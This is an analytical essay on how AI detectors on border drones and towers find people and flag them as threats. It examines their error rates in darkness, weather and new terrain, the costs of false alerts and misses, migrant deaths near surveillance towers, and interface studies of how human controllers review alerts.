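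Results for people at sea are worse still. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (Ning and Vandewalle, 2026) used MOBDrone, a set of rescue videos, and kept the test recordings separate from the start. The better of its two ordinary detectors, RT-DETR, had an AP50 of 35.4 and an AP of 15.6, and found 38 percent of the people at a threshold of 0.25. One typical person measures 23 by 26 pixels in the original video and about 8 by 9 after the reduction to 640 pixels. *MITE-Net* (2026) uses a deliberately difficult selection from SeaDronesSee, another maritime set with similar targets, in which most swimmers cover no more than 256 pixels. CBP's planned coastal towers may have the same difficulty with small targets.

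### New places, weather and cameras

A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. Venkat and Anjali set the threshold of YOLO11n at one mountain location and applied it unchanged at others, where it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false detections as intended. Performance also depends on altitude. In their field videos, the tiled version that did best at 117 meters had the walker among its top 16 detections in only 3.8 percent of frames at 9 meters, presumably because the tiles cut a large, close person into pieces.

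Darkness impairs detection with daylight cameras the most. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) added simulated smoke, dust, rain, glare, blur and darkness to two sets of search-and-rescue images and ran three detectors with fixed thresholds. The detectors found 75 to 89 percent of the people in clear images, 15 to 41 percent in the thickest smoke and 5 to 16 percent in the thickest dust. They found nobody at a light level like dim dusk. Heavy rain had little effect on one set, but the detectors missed nearly everyone in the other, probably because the simulated streaks and blur grew with image size.

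Simulated darkness could be unrealistic, so they also tried one detector on 300 real night images from VisDrone. It found 2 of 759 people. Extra training on darkened images raised that to 4. These are city scenes, unlike the training images, so darkness may not explain the whole failure. But the result is bad enough that relying on a daylight camera for night patrols would be a mistake without testing it in those conditions.

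Most of these failures are misses, so the controller sees no sign of them. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested the detection of other drones in simulated weather and seasons, and also found that the losses came from missed objects rather than false detections. Glare is an exception. On one set, it raised false detections by one detector in *AegisBench* from 33 to 655.

Blur becomes a problem when a camera needs long exposures in poor light. In the maritime test, simulated exposures of 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds reduced the AP of RT-DETR from 15.6 to 14.3, 9.4 and 4.8 respectively, even though Ning and Vandewalle had retrained it for each exposure. They propose event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole images. Their event-based detector kept an AP of 15.6, but they simulated its input from the sharp original video, so the method still needs testing with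 a real event camera.

A change of camera or viewpoint can hurt performance just as much. Common detectors built for ground-level photographs lose 30 to 50 percent of their accuracy on aerial images, according to the survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025). In *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging*, where the targets are again drones, a detector trained on daylight images scored 0.429 on thermal images, against 0.995 for one trained on thermal images. Suitable training data help a lot. *FlyPose* (2026) gained almost 7 points on average across several aerial image sets by training on more of them, mainly because the added data included thermal images. Buyers therefore have reason to ask which camera, altitude and landscape the training images came from.

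### Detectors that take requests in words

Ordinary detectors can recognize only the classes in their training data. Newer "open-vocabulary" models accept a phrase such as "person with a backpack" and search the image for matches. They learn to match words to images from huge numbers of captioned pictures, most of them taken at ground level. A controller could search for something nobody had planned for without waiting for the model to be retrained.

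Open-vocabulary detectors so far do poorly on images from above unless someone trains them further. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five of them on 3,592 drone and satellite images with 80 classes of objects. The best, OWLv2, found 25 percent of the objects, and 69 percent of its detections were false. Grounding DINO found 218 of 86,558 objects when searching for all 80 classes at once. It found at least about ten times as many when searching only for the classes present in each image, but a real controller wouldn't know those in advance.

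Dabaja and Celik (2026), in *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, tested SAM 3 on overhead images. The model can search for objects using words, a marked example, or both. It did badly with words alone, but its accuracy rose sharply when they also marked one example of the object in the same image. This would help a controller who has spotted one vehicle find the rest of a convoy, but it wouldn't help find the first vehicle.

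The wording of the request also affects accuracy. In the forest test, one model's AP for people fell from 57 to 22 when "hiker" replaced "person" in the request, and another model's fell from 54 to 20 with "body". After further training on forest images, Grounding DINO drew 5,172 false "person" boxes on the images without people. The number fell to 301 when the request also included clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags. Kim and colleagues suggest that without those words, the model may label a jacket on the ground as a person because no other label fits better. Adding "cow" and "rock" to a border controller's request might similarly reduce false detections, but someone would have to test whether it also makes the model miss real people.

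### Typical errors

In a thermal image, a person and a deer can both appear as small bright spots at 5 by 3 pixels. Movement over several seconds can help distinguish them. Rocks can look similar too, since they store the sun's heat and may stay warmer than the soil after dark. When the ground is as warm as a person, the person fades into it and the software may miss them. Engineers call this thermal crossover, and *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) includes it among its test conditions.

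Detectors also find false targets in color images. Venkat and Anjali describe how Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 frames from a real search for a missing woman. The detector had 79 percent precision and 84 percent recall on a standard set of search images, but in the real search it labeled bushes, rocks and branches as people, missed members of the search team and produced no useful lead.

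Detection software can report a group as one person. If two people stand close together, non-maximum suppression may delete one of their boxes as a duplicate, or the detector may draw a single box around both. Tsourveloudis shows Grounding DINO drawing a single box around two basketball courts. An agent who expects one person and finds five has good reason to distrust later alerts.

The hardest people to find are those who lie still under trees in dull clothing. Venkat and Anjali filmed one person in ordinary clothes lying in the open, sitting at a tree and half hidden under branches, from 60 to 117 meters. Even with the best setup, the person was among the top 16 detections in at most 7.5 percent of the frames. A bright vest raised this to as much as 100 percent at 90 meters. An older thermal system by Schedl and colleagues, which combines many images to reveal people behind leaves, found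 38 of 42 hidden people. However, the drone flew at 35 meters and one meter per second, which is slower than a person walks. Detection rates from search and rescue may well be too optimistic for border patrols, because lost hikers may wear bright colors and wave at a drone, while people trying to cross a border unseen have strong reasons to wear dull clothing and keep still.

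## From "this is a person" to "this is a threat"

When detection works, the controller learns that a person or vehicle is at a certain place. The track adds direction and speed, and with enough pixels the image may also show a backpack or a rifle. A border agency also wants to know whether the person has a right to be there, what they intend to do and whether they will ask for asylum. A camera can't record any of these. A rancher and a smuggler who walk up the same trail at the same hour can look identical from 100 meters up.

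The best evidence a drone can collect by itself is a track that begins on the far side of the border, because it shows the crossing. But a drone that takes off after a sensor alert usually starts tracking minutes later, and the people it finds may have been on the near side all along.

Human analysts run into the same limits. In April 2025, a CBP crew in Arizona used a Predator drone to look for two adults and a child who had crossed the border and fled from an agent. The drone's radar put a colored dot on anything that moved, and the crew had already identified some of the dots as three Border Patrol agents, three cows and two horses. An analyst then found two people under a bush and radioed that they were "an adult male and a child, I think". They were a mother and her child, according to palabra's *MQ-9 Predator Drones Hunt Migrants at the Border*. Later, the third person threw away a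 pack as he ran. An analyst suspected drugs, because people don't usually throw away food or water. The guess is reasonable, but a man running uphill might also drop his food to run faster, and agents would have to open the pack to find out.

Developers don't always separate detecting a person from judging whether that person is a threat. While the EU's ROBORDER project was running, The Intercept reported that, according to the project's developers, its robots would identify humans and "independently decide whether they represent a threat". In the same article, Kostas Ioannidis, the project's technical manager, said the system would only identify that "this object is human" and "nothing more". The project ended in 2021 without validating its platform.

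The two statements contradict each other less than they seem to. Ioannidis was answering questions about facial recognition and traits such as age and skin color, so he may only have meant that the system would not identify individuals. His "nothing more" can't be literally true, since the cameras were also supposed to recognize guns and vehicles. The claim about deciding is the reporter's paraphrase. Stefanos Vrochidis, the project manager, described robots that scan for threats using information from human operators. Most likely, the detector would have reported a human or a gun, and a rule written by people would have classified some combinations as threats.

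Other projects have similar aims. Chiusi's *The Automated Fortress Europe* lists EU-funded systems meant to detect "abnormal behavior". It also lists DARLENE, which develops augmented reality for police officers and is supposed to show them whether the people in a building are friends, foes or in need of medical help. In the United States, towers and drones help CBP "ascertain the threat level", according to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site.

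### Rules for suspicion

To label a person a threat, software needs rules about where, when and how people move. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026) describes a very simple rule from industrial security. A humanoid robot raises an alert if someone is in a restricted zone, outside the permitted hours and not authorized to be there. It checks authorization by comparing the person's appearance with a database of authorized staff. The robot's precision for intruders was 97 percent.

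On an industrial site, anyone who meets all three conditions is almost by definition an intruder. No border region has a database of everyone who may walk there, so an agency that adopts the rule has to drop the last condition. Anyone who lives in the zone and goes out before dawn meets the other two, place and time.

Zones can also protect people. CBP's towers can be programmed to exclude areas such as homes on private ranches, according to Axios' *U.S. deploys AI in "virtual border wall"* (2023). This helps a rancher in the yard but not on the way to a distant pasture, and the exclusion is optional. Some older camera towers in Arizona stand in residential neighborhoods, where EFF warns that they can film homes on both sides of the border.

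Rules about movement need numbers, which developers seldom publish. Bhise, Ahirrao and colleagues (2026), in *TriNetra*, a surveillance system that combines color and thermal cameras, give all of theirs, so anyone can work out whom the system would flag:

- It flags a person for loitering after at least 150 frames in which they move less than 0.01 of their own height in the image per frame. At 25 frames a second, that means six seconds at less than about 0.4 meters a second, which is long enough to catch someone tying a shoelace.
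- An erratic path is one that leaves the person less than 40 percent as far from the start as the distance they walked. Someone who walks 100 meters along a fence and 50 meters back qualifies.
- Pacing means at least two reversals of direction within the last 20 measurements of velocity.
- A person has dwelt in a restricted zone after 25 frames inside it, or one second.

Bhise and colleagues set these values by hand and plan to add a "threat-reasoning" stage later. But the word "loitering" already suggests a motive, and the same numbers would fit "resting" just as well. The rules would also need adjusting for drones. From straight above, a standing person is about 50 centimeters long in the image, so the maximum speed that counts as loitering drops to about 0.13 meters a second. A drone might therefore not flag a slow walker whom a tower would.

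*I-SAFE* (2019), an older system, combines several weak signs using rules written by an expert. The rules weigh how long someone stays in view, the time of day, the number of people, and changes of speed and direction. One or two people at night receive the most attention. That may suit a closed building, but near a border the same rule also covers a couple walking their dog. The administrator can make the system less tolerant at certain times, which changes who counts as suspicious without any new evidence about them.

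Instead of writing rules, developers can have software learn what is usual and flag the rest. *Interactive Surveillance Technologies for Dense Crowds* (2018) measures how far one pedestrian's movement differs from that of the others, and calls it an anomaly if the difference exceeds a threshold. Someone walking against the crowd is therefore an anomaly, but would not be if enough others walked the same way. *Understanding Policy and Technical Aspects of AI-Enabled Smart Video Surveillance* (2023) also makes the definition of anomalous behavior depend on the setting. At a border, this approach can flag a surveyor because hardly anyone else walks in the area, and miss smugglers on a route where smuggling is common.

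Records can provide information that a camera can't. According to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, CBP software flagged a car in Southern California in 2023 because its record of border crossings looked suspicious, and a further check turned up 75 kilos of drugs. The software could do this because it had the car's history, which a drone doesn't have for a stranger on foot. The case also doesn't show how many commuters with the same crossing pattern had no drugs.

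### Five people near a border

The table applies the rules to five people a drone might film in the same valley.

| Person | What the camera can show | Rules that could flag them | What the camera can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident out after dark | One person who walks away from a house and back | Time of day, group size, erratic path | That they live there |
| Farm worker mending a fence | Someone with a tool who stops often and turns around | Zone, loitering, pacing | Their job |
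| Aid volunteer leaving water | A small group with packs on a remote trail | Zone, route, group size | Why they carry the packs |
| Asylum seeker | A family walking away from the border | Zone, route, time of day | That they want to ask for protection |
| Person in medical distress | Someone who wanders slowly or lies still | Loitering, erratic path | That they are ill |

An agency could write exceptions for the resident and the farm worker, such as ignoring one ranch during working hours, but these would work only until a smuggler learned of them. The aid volunteer is harder to exempt. Volunteers leave water where migrants walk, so they use the same trails, carry similar packs and stop in the same places. Any rule that flags migrants by their movement will also flag volunteers.

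Whether an alert for an asylum seeker is correct depends on what the agency counts as a target. If a target is anyone who crosses between official crossing points, an alert for a family looking for an agent to surrender to is correct. If a target is someone who poses a danger or wants to evade the agents, the same alert is false. Software can't resolve this, because the family's track is the same under both definitions.

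The wording of the label matters for a person in distress. A loitering rule may well find someone who has collapsed, but an agent who reads "loitering" has less reason to bring water and a medic than one who reads "possibly injured". A rule that requires movement would miss someone lying still, as would a radar that marks only moving objects, like the one on the Predator.

### Ten thousand tracks a week

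Suppose a group of drones produces 10,000 tracks a week, of which 50 are real targets, defined here as people who have crossed between official crossing points. The software has 90 percent recall and a 2 percent false-positive rate, so it raises 45 true alerts and, from the 9,950 harmless tracks, 199 false ones. The agency can also choose a stricter threshold with 70 percent recall and a 0.2 percent false-positive rate. These figures are illustrative, and no agency has published real ones.

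| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 45 | 35 |
| False alerts | 199 | about 20 |
| All alerts | 244 | about 55 |
| Missed targets | 5 | 15 |
| Precision | 18% | 64% |

Before any alert, the odds that a track is a real target are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. An alert multiplies these odds by the recall divided by the false-positive rate. At the looser threshold, that is 0.90/0.02 = 45, which gives odds of 45 to 199, or a precision of 18 percent. At the stricter threshold, the multiplier is 350, which gives odds of 350 to 199, or a precision of 64 percent. An alert is strong evidence at both thresholds, but the starting odds are very low.

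Those starting odds change with the number of people crossing. DHS counted 98,708 apprehensions on the southwest border in all of fiscal year 2026, which Rahman reports is 60 percent fewer than in the busiest month under President Biden. An average month in 2026 therefore had about a thirtieth as many apprehensions as that peak month. The number of cattle and ranch workers presumably did not fall with it. If the real targets in the example drop from 50 to 5 a week and nothing else changes, the looser threshold gives 4 or 5 true alerts and 200 false ones, a precision of about 2 percent. The stricter threshold's precision is still only 15 percent. A threshold that an agency tested in a busy year can thus become nearly useless in a quiet one, even though the software works as well as before.

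The definition of a target also affects precision. Suppose 20 of the 50 people want to surrender and ask for asylum, and the agency counts only the other 30 as threats. With the looser threshold, the controller still receives 244 alerts, but only 27 are correct, so precision drops from 18 to 11 percent.

### What each error costs

Neither threshold is better in itself. The choice depends on how bad a false alert is compared with a miss, which decision theory turns into a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a track is a real target, c_F the cost of a false alert and c_M the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_F, because it does harm only if the track is harmless. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × c_M. The alert is the cheaper option when

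p > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alert, the software should raise an alert whenever the probability that the person is a threat is above 1/10. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold should be 1/2.

In the weekly example, moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one finds 10 more real targets and adds about 179 false alerts. By the same reasoning, this is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 18 times as bad as a false alert. An agency that chooses the stricter threshold implicitly judges that a miss is less than 18 times as bad.

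Engineers often decide how to weigh misses against false alerts without noticing. Several tests of detectors use a threshold of 0.25, which would treat a miss as three times as bad as a false alert if the scores were true probabilities. They usually aren't, so the implied relative weight is unknown. An agency that wants to apply the rule first has to check how often tracks with a given score turn out to be real.

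The values of c_F and c_M are judgements about what matters, so they can't be estimated from footage. They differ greatly between rescue and enforcement. For a rescue team, a miss can mean a death, while a false alert can mean a wasted flight. If the team considers the death a thousand times as bad, it should look at any track with a probability above about 0.1 percent. In the weekly example, the average track has a probability of 0.5 percent, so the team would want to see nearly everything that the software can't confidently rule out. For a patrol, a miss may mean that one person gets past, while a false alert can end with armed agents stopping a farm worker. If the agency considers these equally bad, it should not send agents after a track with a probability below 50 percent.

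Border agencies tend to want one system for both rescue and enforcement. The ROBORDER partners' summary on CORDIS lists better search and rescue and better identification of illegal activities among the expected benefits. Border authorities told Context, for *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*, that they need surveillance to find and save people. That may be true, but a single threshold can't serve both purposes well. Separate scores for distress and crossing, each with its own threshold, would at least make the two decisions visible.

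The costs also depend on what follows the alert. A closer look by the drone takes little effort, so a low probability can justify it, but the same track may not justify sending a truck. If a controller rejects every false alert, c_F is mostly the controller's time, which favors a loose threshold. That argument depends on how well the controller reviews the 244 alerts.

An agency that counts only its agents' time will set c_F too low, because the farm worker bears most of the harm from a false alert. The rule also gives correct decisions a cost of zero, although surveillance can push migrants onto more dangerous routes even if the software never makes a mistake. A peer-reviewed study from 2019, which Coda Story describes, found this effect in southern Arizona.

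### Harm from false alerts

A false alert does little damage if the crew dismisses it after a glance at the screen. The chase in Arizona suggests what can happen if agents pursue someone instead. The mother and child ran when agents came toward them on motorcycles. The man fell hard as he fled, kept going and hid under a bush until a helicopter landed beside him. These three had crossed the border, so the crew was following the right people. But a family of hikers might also run from strangers on motorcycles, and the crew would probably take their running as proof that the alert was correct.

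The old ground sensors also led agents to people who were doing nothing wrong. People can suspect the wrong person without a sensor too, and with worse results. In 1997, a Marine on an anti-drug mission in West Texas shot and killed Esequiel Hernández Jr., an 18-year-old American who was herding goats and carrying a rifle. The Marshall Project recalls the killing while describing a road that now also passes an autonomous tower. A modern detector might well have recognized the person and the rifle, but it would not have shown that he was tending his goats.

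The agency's figures on the usefulness of its equipment rarely include needless stops, because when agents stop a resident and let her go, there is no apprehension to credit to the drone.

### Harm from misses and unanswered alerts

The evidence on people nobody found is much more extensive. O'Donnell and Guo (2026), in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, describe José Morales Bernal, 31, who walked through the desert of southern New Mexico one morning in April 2024. Three surveillance towers were close enough to see him. Newsroom America's summary of their investigation, *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026), adds that landfill workers noticed him before the Border Patrol did. He died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower.

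For the investigation, journalists compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the positions of nearly 600 towers. More than 1,050 people had died within a tower's advertised range between 2015 and early 2026, including more than 110 near Anduril's autonomous towers since 2021. Current and former agents and officials described software that classified groups of people as cattle. A filter that alerts agents only to humans would not alert them to such a group, so neither the agents nor a controller would have anything to confirm or reject.

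A death near a tower doesn't prove that the software missed someone, as Anduril pointed out in its reply. A hill may have blocked the view, or the tower may have been broken. The journalists found that most of the deaths were not in blind spots, which makes a blocked view less likely but doesn't rule out a broken tower. The figures also can't be used to calculate recall, because they don't include the people the towers did find.

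Individual cases are just as hard to explain. Perlmutter (2026), in *She died at the San Diego border*, writes that Graciela Gómez Hernández sent her family a last message from the mountains east of San Diego on a September afternoon. According to Newsroom America's *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026), she said she could not go on, and her remains were not collected for about two weeks. One tower stood a mile away and a newer one 1.4 miles away, behind a hill. It is unclear whether either detected her, and the Border Patrol did not answer when the journalists asked whether the nearer one was working. Hers was one of at least 138 deaths within range of a tower on that part of the border in four years. In more than half of them, a camera would have had a clear view of the spot.

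Some people may have died after a correct alert. Agents told the journalists that they were stretched too thin to respond to every alert. A looser threshold, which follows from the cost rule for rescue, could make this worse. In the weekly example, it would find 10 more people but add 179 false alerts. Bryce Peterson of the aid group No More Deaths instead blames the agency's priorities, saying people in need of rescue "are not a priority". If Peterson is right, better software would save few of these people.

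CBP could find out which of these explanations is right by checking each death against its tower and alert records. It has no process for doing so, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026), and it typically deletes footage after 30 days unless someone opens an internal review. Some bodies lay unnoticed for weeks or months, so by the time anyone found them, CBP may already have deleted the footage that could show whether the software missed a person or an agent ignored an alert.

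## What the controller sees and how the question is put

An alert can reach the controller as just a box on an image, or with a score, a recommended action and a written explanation. Designers add these extras to help the controller answer faster or more accurately. Researchers have tested them with naval sonar, simulated drones and laboratory alarms rather than on border patrols, so the results vary in how well they apply to border work.

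### Boxes and colored markers

Drawing a box or circle around an object may not save the controller time in finding it. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested this with 36 military personnel trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. In most sessions, software drew dashed circles around suspected targets, and the participants clicked "Accept" or "Reject" for each. They found 79.4 percent of the targets with the circles and 78.7 percent without. They took an average of 103 minutes with the circles and 89 without, although the evidence for a real difference in time was weak.

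The participants accepted 21 to 27 percent of the false circles and rejected 17 to 22 percent of the correct ones, depending on the session. Border agencies haven't published their error rate, but these figures give a rough idea of it because the participants were trained staff who answered alerts with two buttons and had few real targets to find. However, the seabed doesn't move, the participants had up to three hours per session, and they searched the whole image, whereas a border controller may look only at the alerts.

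A controller has much less time when someone is walking out of view. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), Baker, Hinton and colleagues gave 17 people 2.5 seconds to judge each object. The participants wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the view from a drone flying at 25 meters. A marker over each object was red if the software classified it as a target and blue if not. The researchers had warned participants that the software made mistakes and told them to judge for themselves. In poor light, participants were right about 84 percent of the time overall, but only 43.5 percent of the time when the marker was the wrong color, which is worse than guessing at random.

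A simulated majority vote of eight participants did no better (42.6 percent), because the wrong color misled most of them in the same direction. A second controller who sees the same marker may therefore be a weak check on the first.

Showing the marker later might help. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, compared a marker that showed its color instantly with a delayed one, apparently testing the same 17 people on both. When the color was wrong, participants were right 50.2 percent of the time with the instant marker and 61.1 percent with the delayed one. The instant marker was also less accurate, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the delay. But people would normally follow a less accurate marker less, so the delay probably did help.

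### Scores and graded alerts

The controller should be able to use the confidence score next to the box to decide how closely to look. This works only if alerts scored 0.9 are right about nine times in ten, which is rarely true of a detector's raw scores. The scores also have to be checked more than once, because their accuracy changes with the number of people crossing. In the weekly example of 10,000 tracks, the looser threshold's precision fell from 18 to about 2 percent when that number fell by nine tenths. Scores that were accurate in the busy season would therefore be far too high in the quiet one.

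Designers can also replace the number with a few levels, such as "possible", "likely" and "almost certain", to address a common problem with alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that safety systems usually have very low thresholds so that they miss as little as possible. The many false alarms make people trust the system less and respond more slowly or not at all. Graded alerts let software report weak evidence without sounding the same alarm as for strong evidence.

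In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared an ordinary alarm with alarms that had three or four levels, and participants made the fewest wrong decisions with four. More levels might not always help, though, because users may simplify the task by treating the two lowest levels alike (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019). *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* mentions a driving-simulator study in which graded warnings led to fewer inappropriate reactions to unnecessary warnings than a single alarm did. Graded alerts could well have similar benefits at the border if the agency checks how often each level is right.

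### A threshold the operator can move

*Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets the operator decide when an alarm should sound. The drone films zebras, giraffes and wild horses, which run away if it disturbs them too much. The software classifies each animal's behavior and calculates the share of the herd with raised heads, a sign of vigilance. The operator uses a slider to set the share that triggers the alarm, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. In the researchers' experience, about 0.5 suits herds that are used to people and 0.2 suits herds that aren't.

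A warning indicator is green while the share is below half the threshold and yellow from there up to the threshold. If the share stays above the threshold for three consecutive images, the indicator turns red and a chime sounds once. If the share stays above the threshold for more than ten seconds, a prompt starts flashing.

Kline and colleagues ran the software on recordings of seven missions. In the four where the animals fled, the software detected raised vigilance 22 to 91 seconds earlier, with an average of 51. The researchers calculate that an operator who responded within five seconds would have obtained 83 percent usable images, compared with 72 percent under manual piloting. But they simulated the operator's response, and a recording can't show whether backing off would have calmed the animals. Seven missions are also too few to tell how often the system would raise false alarms.

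Escalating warnings would suit border work, because the evidence about a track often grows as the drone gets closer. The slider is riskier. An ecologist who sets the threshold too high soon finds out because the herd runs, but a border controller gets no such sign, since people the software ignores produce no alerts. A tired controller could also raise the threshold just to get fewer alerts.

Still, thresholds adjusted to conditions can work better than a single fixed one. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared two groups of 15 participants who cared for patients. The group whose alarm thresholds matched the patient's condition had fewer alarms and answered a larger share of them. A border agency could get some of this benefit by letting a supervisor set thresholds for each area and season, and by logging every change.

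### Explanations from the drone

An explanation should let the controller check why the software reached its conclusion. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) tested explanations in an interface for supervising four search-and-rescue drones. The study analyzed answers from 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience, who watched recorded missions of about 90 seconds and described what had happened. When a drone changed its behavior, a short text next to its icon described the event and the drone's response, for example that it was flying lower and slower because of mist. In some missions, a larger box added details and pictures from the drone's camera.

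In one mission, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and started following it. The online workers perceived only 23 percent of the mission's status correctly, compared with 62.5 percent in a mission where a drone correctly reported mist. Of these workers, 87.5 percent knew what the drone was doing, so they hadn't overlooked the alert. Most had also looked at the video or wanted to. Five of the seven experts also believed there was a person.

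Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment can't establish this because nobody watched the same mission without an explanation, and the two missions they compare involved different events. Most of the experts did miss the mistake even though they had both an explanation and the video. A better test would record people's judgments before and after they see the explanation. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this for simulated attacks on drones, which makes it possible to count how often people abandon a correct judgment for wrong advice.

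When two drones reported something at once, 64 percent of the online workers understood both events with short explanations, compared with 48 percent with detailed ones. In both missions, one drone had correctly detected a person and the other had reported mist that didn't exist. All seven experts confirmed the person when they saw the short version, but only two noticed that the mist was false. Border controllers might also check a reported person carefully and overlook a mistake about the weather or the drone's position.

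The interface displayed the detailed box only when the drone's confidence was low. This gives the controller less to read, but it also leaves them the least information for checking high-confidence mistakes, such as the false mist in the short version. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest that the software should instead prompt people to inspect the video when confidence is low, which they expect to work better than showing a score. They didn't test this, and it would not help with high-confidence mistakes either.

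Other studies are more favorable to explanations. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews experiments in which people more often accepted correct proposals and rejected wrong ones when the system showed more of its reasoning. Explanations may help people who have time to use them but distract those who don't. If so, a border controller could benefit from one when deciding whether to send agents to a distant trail, but not when three alerts arrive in the same minute.

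### Recommendations and ranked queues

The software can recommend an action, such as following someone or sending agents, as well as report what it has found. This saves the controller a step, but it combines the question of what the target is with the question of what to do about it. A controller who rejects "send agents" may have seen a cow, or a person whom no agent is free to meet. If the log contains only the rejection, nobody can later tell which it was.

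People may welcome an AI assistant whether or not it improves their decisions. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants in a simulated drone triage task reported less workload when they had one. The results cover workload, trust and clarity of communication, but not whether participants made better decisions.

If several alerts are waiting, the software can queue them. In the simulated military mission of *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants worked with four drones to classify targets as friendly, neutral or enemy. A list sorted the drones' reports into "urgent" and "solved" and marked the ones a participant had already opened. Participants could also watch all four cameras and take their own pictures if they thought a drone had missed something.

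The order of the queue matters most when the controller can't get through it. Sorting by score puts the clearest cases first, though they benefit least from a human check, and leaves the doubtful ones unreviewed. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend prioritizing uncertain actions that would do serious damage if wrong. In border work, that would move a faint figure lying still in the heat ahead of an obvious group on a road.

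### What happens if nobody answers

If the controller answers every alert in time, it makes no difference whether the system waits for approval or goes ahead unless the controller objects within a time limit. Suppose the controller reviews only 60 percent of the 244 alerts in the weekly example and, of those, accepts 80 percent of the true ones and 25 percent of the false ones, roughly as the sonar searchers did. If agents need approval to go out, they respond to about 22 true alerts and 30 false ones. If they go out unless the controller objects, they respond to about 40 true alerts and 109 false ones.

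Going ahead by default may be right for rescue, where misses do so much harm. For enforcement, it would send agents to many people nobody had looked at. The default does more damage if the system records silence as a confirmation. In this example, the log would contain about 98 confirmations that nobody gave, and the agency would overestimate precision if it relied on them.

### Two buttons or three

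A controller with only "confirm" and "reject" buttons has to guess when the image is unclear, as thermal images of distant people often are. A third button for "cannot tell" would keep those guesses out of the log. Pressing it must trigger an action, such as a second pass by the drone, because otherwise the alert remains open.

A third button, for "cannot tell", is useful only if people know when they are unsure. The sonar searchers knew this to some extent. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence was 3.65 when they correctly identified a target and 2.11 when they wrongly identified one. The participants with 2.5 seconds per object were much worse at judging when they were unsure. When the marker's color was wrong, they were right only about 58 percent of the time even in the answers they were most confident about. The button would therefore probably catch fewer mistakes when the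 controller is in a hurry.

### A still image or the video

A controller can judge a still image in a second, and sending it takes little bandwidth. But if the software selects the highest-scoring image, the controller sees a rock or a deer at the moment it looked most like a person. A still also leaves out movement, which can help the controller distinguish a person from a rock or a deer.

Some participants in the explanation study looked at the pictures in the detailed box instead of the live video. When only one drone reported an event, over 80 percent of participants looked at the video or mentioned wanting to, but when two drones did, only about 20 percent watched both streams. A short clip that plays automatically with the alert could make checking easier, although it would take longer to view than a still.

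### Long watches and rare targets

Over a full week, 244 alerts average one every 41 minutes. If the number of people crossing falls by 90%, a true alert comes about every 37 hours. A controller who handled all the alerts during an eight-hour shift would then see a real target in roughly one shift in five.

Rare targets are easy to miss. Smith and colleagues summarize earlier research that found people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. They may also stop once they have found one target, or because they assume the software has marked every target. A controller at the border could therefore confirm the first person in a group and overlook the others under the trees.

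Good software reduces this problem by removing harmless tracks. But in the quiet week, only about 2 percent of alerts are real targets, so a controller who rejected every alert would be right about 98 percent of the time.

Tiredness had a less obvious effect in the sonar study, in which participants stayed awake for about 24 hours. They found 78.3 percent of the targets in the last session, about as many as when they were rested. But their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right, and their average confidence in false identifications rose from 2.11 to 2.46.

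The effect of a long session also depends on the task. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* divided a long visual task into quarters. In one version, the rate of false alarms rose from 2.6 percent in the first quarter to 3.6 percent in the second and stayed about there. In another version, it fell from 3.2 to 2.6 percent. These changes are small, and an agency would have to test its own controllers to find out how long a shift should be.

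### How many drones one person can supervise

In the study with the most vehicles per controller, researchers at Oregon State University found that one person could control more than 100 without "an undue workload", according to IoT World Today's *Study Finds Single Operator Can Control 100+ Drones; Revolutionizing Disaster Response*. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* also reports moments of overload. The controllers assigned tasks to vehicles that largely navigated by themselves. More importantly for border work, QR codes represented the hazards, according to ZME Science, so the controllers did not have to decide whether a blurry shape was a person.

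The studies in which people had to interpret camera images used far fewer drones. The explanation study had four, and one participant still found it "difficult to watch all four drones at once". The median workload scores were 66 and 72.5 in the two missions with one event, and 86 and 84.5 in the missions where two drones reported something at once and one was wrong. All of these missions had the same number of drones, so simultaneous events probably caused much of the extra load. An agency should therefore limit the number of alerts per controller rather than the number of drones, since a hundred drones over empty desert could well be easier to supervise than four beside a busy road.

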